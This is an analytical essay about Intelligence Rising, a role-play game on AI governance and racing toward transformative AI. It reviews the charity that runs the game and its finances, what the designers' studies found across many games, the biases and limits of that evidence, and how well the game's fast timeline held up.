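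The handover moved the game to a different legal entity but did not put it under independent leadership, since Avin also chaired the charity and led its strategy. Trustees are unpaid, except that Avin may receive a fee for facilitating games. CSER still presents Intelligence Rising as one of its tools, and its page on the game invites organisations to request a quote.

The game came to rely less on Avin to run sessions. He facilitated 17 of the 27 games before the charity registered, some with a colleague, but only three of the 16 afterwards. Fox facilitated 11 of those 16. Avin may have run other games that the paper excludes, so the real shift could be smaller. By April 2024, the charity had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training.

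Donations paid for most of this. In its first accounts, the charity reported £222,940 in donations and £8,745 from charitable activities, so less than 4% of its income came from its own work. If the £8,745 came entirely from the ten paid games the appendix lists for that period, each game brought in less than £900 on average. About two-thirds of the donated money was for a documentary by the production company Nice Light and did not support the game directly. The charity also carried over money that the project had received from the Long-Term Future Fund.

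The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows that total income rose from about £232,000 in those first accounts to about £306,000 in the year to 5 April 2025. The charity spent £220,105 that year, according to the Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, and had three trustees and two volunteers.

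## What did the playtests and later games show, and how far can they be trusted?

Nearly all the evidence about how Intelligence Rising plays out comes from its designers, who published a short list of observations in the 2020 paper and a much longer study in 2025. Some players have also written about their own sessions.

### The first structured games

Avin and colleagues had played only a few structured games when they wrote the 2020 paper, and they call its results preliminary. Players knew some roles much better than others. Many had at least some idea of what a US president can do, but not of what the head of an AI laboratory does day to day.

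As teams gained capabilities, more research projects became available, and the number of options could overwhelm players. They chose at random, settled quickly for something good enough, or fixated on one distant technology. The designers accept that the rules partly caused this, but suspect that real laboratories could face the same problem if AI speeds up AI research. Even so, the designers later simplified the technology tree.

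In almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to reach a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily when they started early or recognised a common threat, such as a major accident or a dangerous technology close to completion. Teams facing such a threat sometimes excused earlier spying and poaching.

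### One online game, as its players remembered it

The players of one online game, which Gruetzemacher facilitated, wrote down their recollections soon afterwards. The American and Chinese teams had spent about six years of game time negotiating a pact to stop most research into new AI capabilities and focus on safety. Meanwhile, China built up its cyber power and nearly won outright. The Americans privately told Alphabet that they would overlook research into cyber weapons, which the pact prohibited. Alphabet went further and openly began work towards AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters, the American president responded with nuclear weapons, and China prevailed. It then spent years checking the safety of its own system, and the final dice roll went well.

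One of the American players was unnerved by how easily they had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. When Alphabet broke the pact, the American team had already used both its actions, and this player panicked for the two minutes available. Alphabet's player had reasoned that if somebody was going to build the technology, it should be the company that had done the most safety research. China's player admitted omitting a promise not to hack from the second draft of the treaty, which the Americans signed in a hurry.

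The account is vivid, but it also gives reason to read such stories with caution. The American player pointed out that the rules allowed one team to win or everyone to lose, but not a shared victory. This player had realised that a rival's victory was better than everyone losing, but felt they should not act on this, to keep the game fun and competitive. Gruetzemacher thought Alphabet's open breach of the treaty was less realistic than a secret one, but called the session the most interesting and entertaining he had run online.

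### How the designers studied 43 games

The 2025 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers almost 200 hours of play, but it relies mainly on memory. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, which leaves at least 15 or so games with neither a form nor a report.

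Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, led a structured elicitation, a procedure for drawing out and combining expert judgements:

1. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher agreed on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how their own views had changed.
2. Saeri gave each of them the forms from the games that he had run.
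3. Each wrote his own list of answers.
4. The three grouped the answers on a shared online board and discussed what to call each group.

Writing separate lists first makes it harder for one person to dominate, but the three facilitators' lists were not independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years, as they acknowledge. The paper also reports most frequencies in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games". The forms could have supplied counts for 17 games, but the authors do not publish the rankings.

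### What the facilitators saw

The table lists some of the main findings and the features of the game that make each one more likely. The third column is an interpretation of the rules, not a result from the study.

| Finding | How often | What in the game favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies race each other | Almost always, when all research is public | Research brings talent, products and a route to victory |
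| Governments react late and stability falls | Most games | New products create harms, and governments have two actions a turn |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | "Quite a few" games | The runner-up loses if the leader succeeds |
| Several teams reach RTAI on the final turn | Often | A public breakthrough helps every team |
| A party breaks a treaty to slow or share development | Usually, in the few games with such a treaty | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply |
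| A team delays RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | Never | A team that waits may lose its chance to win |

In most games, states raced each other indirectly by funding companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. States raced directly in a large minority of games, which often required a government to nationalise a company. Companies spent much of their negotiating time telling governments how important safety was, but then put most of their research effort into capabilities and rushed to fill the gaps in safety near the end.

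Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the second bloc had both a reason to steal and the means. Even when a company and its government pooled their defences, attackers could get in with a successful dice roll. Players who had not protected their systems were often shocked to lose years of work. Governments rarely prioritised auditing the companies.

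Conflict over computing power was also common. In around a third of the most recent games, it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan and led the Chinese military to seize the island's advanced chip factories. This set American companies back but did not stop AI progress. A few games included nuclear strikes. According to the facilitators, military conflict never improved the ending, since it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

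Some games did go well. They were most likely to do so when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed treaties with strict verification. Pausing before anyone reached RTAI also helped, although the authors concede that this may be less realistic. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, but they add that this could reflect the player's own opinions or a cynical bid for soft power.

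### Which findings did the rules produce?

The finding about slow governments is the easiest to discount, because the designers built it into the game. In their example, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI or hostile actions between the United States and China.

The players were responsible for some of the short-sightedness. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued RTAI or tried to automate large numbers of jobs. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then lost interest, though no rule required them to. But a government team with four actions a turn instead of two might have looked far-sighted. The core rules barely changed over the 43 games, so we can't tell from the study how much of the short-sightedness came from the players and how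 much from the limit on their actions.

The attacks by runners-up should be treated with similar caution. The facilitators say these attacks have made them significantly more worried about a war over AI. They argue that a state could see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty guarantees its autonomy. This is plausible, but a player about to lose a four-hour game risks little by attacking, whereas a real government would have to live with the result. The authors acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is another's loss.

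The finding that no team chose to delay RTAI is better evidence about players. Facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game, and many players already knew about AI safety. A team that delayed would also have been memorable, so the missing forms weaken this finding less than they weaken claims about what happened "often".

But the rules affect how attractive waiting is. Suppose a team's system has a 70% chance of being safe now and would have a 90% chance after another turn. Let *q* be the chance that a rival deploys first and ends the race. This leaves out the possibility that both deploy at once.

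- A team that cares only about winning has a 70% chance if it deploys now and a chance of 0.9 × (1 − *q*) if it waits. It should wait only if *q* is below about 22%.
- A team that cares only about humanity's survival, and thinks the rival's system has a 50% chance of being safe, should wait if *q* is below 50%.
- If the same team thinks the rival's system is as safe as its own is now, waiting is never worse, whatever the value of *q*.

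Several teams often reached RTAI on the final turn, when a team that wants to win gains nothing by waiting. Their refusals to wait therefore show that safety-minded people will take the risk when competing under these rules, but not how a company would act if it could wait six months and still be in business.

In the online game described earlier, China did spend years on safety checks after it had defeated its rivals. That game may not be one of the 43, or the authors may not count a delay by a team with no one left to race. Either way, competition seems to have mattered more than indifference to safety.

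The broken treaties are weaker evidence. "Usually" describes only the few games that had an agreement to slow or share the development of RTAI, and the defection check reminds players that they can cheat.

### Does the game follow the plot of a thriller?

Players expect a role-play to be eventful. They may choose betrayal over a dull but sensible compromise because it makes a better story, and the facilitator may reward them for it. Avin had criticised fiction for favouring extreme futures, and role-play can have the same fault.

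Players' comments make this a serious objection. The American player in the online game admitted switching between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist who had somehow got into government. In *agi development role playing game*, a participant who played with members of several local effective altruism groups called the session "very entertaining" and credited the players and the people running it. A player of a different AI game, interviewed by the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, suggested that it is easy to relax your morals when you have material goals.

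Avin and colleagues value role-play for its improbable scenarios and argue that people often reject predictions that differ from their own, so they would not regard every strange ending as a failure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that expert players make the stories more realistic. Players often objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to control what happened next. The authors say this objection may be a sound judgement about markets, but that it could also be a blind spot, citing the power of the East India Company in the 1700s.

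These replies justify using the game to find possibilities to examine by other means, but not treating a story as likely because it recurs.

### Who designed, judged and played the games?

The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it, recalled the results and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among their limitations and accept that they pushed the stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. They also note that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They used Saeri's procedure as a partial remedy, and they call for other teams to design and run games so that people can compare the results. Only games by other teams would deal with the problem, because no procedure for collecting memories can remove a bias that had already affected a facilitator's rulings.

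The players were a narrow group too. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to join those fields. The authors say the players tended to be young, educated and affluent. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 34 were in Europe or the United States and one was in Singapore, and the authors recommend running games elsewhere.

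This matters most for the findings about China. Players in the Chinese government role tended to put safety first, and often sat with the Chinese company's players and planned as one team without being told to. The facilitators report that, over the years, they grew more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected Western states' autonomy. But they also report that their mostly American and European players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that confident portrayals were not necessarily accurate. The games are therefore poor evidence of how China's leaders would behave.

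The finding about American elections has the same weakness. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and earlier agreements, and that even US citizens had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was happening then. Real events may support him, but the games mainly show how a particular group of players imagined a Republican president.

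The narrow pool of players makes their refusal to delay more striking. If people who worry about AI safety would not wait, there is little reason to expect players who have never thought about it to be more patient.

### Was the fast timeline right?

The designers chose a fast timeline for the game partly for dramatic and practical reasons. They also argued in 2020 that if AI might transform society within decades, decision-makers needed to prepare for the choices they would face. But they called rapid progress "in no way certain" and were exploring versions of the game with less dramatic changes.

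By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had changed their minds about the pace. They wrote in a preprint that year that, to their chagrin, the accelerated rate had proved surprisingly accurate. They judged the technology tree a reasonable approximation of progress up to 2024. They had not specifically anticipated ChatGPT, but they had included a surge in the popularity of AI products.

This was partly luck, because the designers had exaggerated the pace for teaching purposes and many forecasters turned out to have been too cautious. The authors cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the forecasts of AI capabilities and computing power due to resolve in 2024 or 2025 were all too low. They also judge their own tree without publishing a comparison of its levels with the dates of real advances. A game that starts in 2020 with two-year turns would have finished only its second turn by 2024,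 so their judgement covers the early technologies but not the later turns, when most of the attacks, broken treaties and safety rolls take place.

The games were less accurate about which companies would matter than about how fast AI would advance. The designers concentrated on large companies and treated start-ups as outside shocks, although start-ups were producing many of the most innovative systems. They had chosen Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. The rise of companies releasing open models, such as Mistral and Meta, was also hard to represent. In the games that involved Taiwan, facilitators assumed that a new chip factory in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027. By 2024 they expected it to open in 2028, so the games may have understated the damage from losing Taiwan's factories.

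### Did playing change anyone's mind?

The facilitators believe the game can greatly change players' beliefs. They report that many players came away with more humility about strategic planning and a better understanding of why cybersecurity and computing power matter. Players also tended to start with concerns about privacy, bias and disinformation and move on to catastrophic risks. That shift is hard to interpret because the technology tree presents more dangerous systems as the game goes on.

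Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games. They promised a more rigorous evaluation based on surveys and interviews, which the preprint lists as a forthcoming paper by Lara Mani and others. Avin also wrote in 2024 that more papers on the game were coming. The team does not appear to have published the evaluation by December 2026.

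The evidence of the game's effect on players consists of the facilitators' impressions, players' enthusiasm and a few personal accounts. The American player in the online game said it had given them a visceral sense, for the first time, of how a few minutes of confusion could end in disaster. Nobody has shown how common such reactions are or whether they last. Many players were already concerned about AI, so a useful study would need to question them before the session, just after it and again some months later. It would also need to compare them with similar people who had read or discussed the same material without playing, and to distinguish learning from persuasion. The designers chose the game's pace partly to change players' expectations, so a survey that found such a change would show that the game is persuasive, but not that the players' new beliefs are more accurate.
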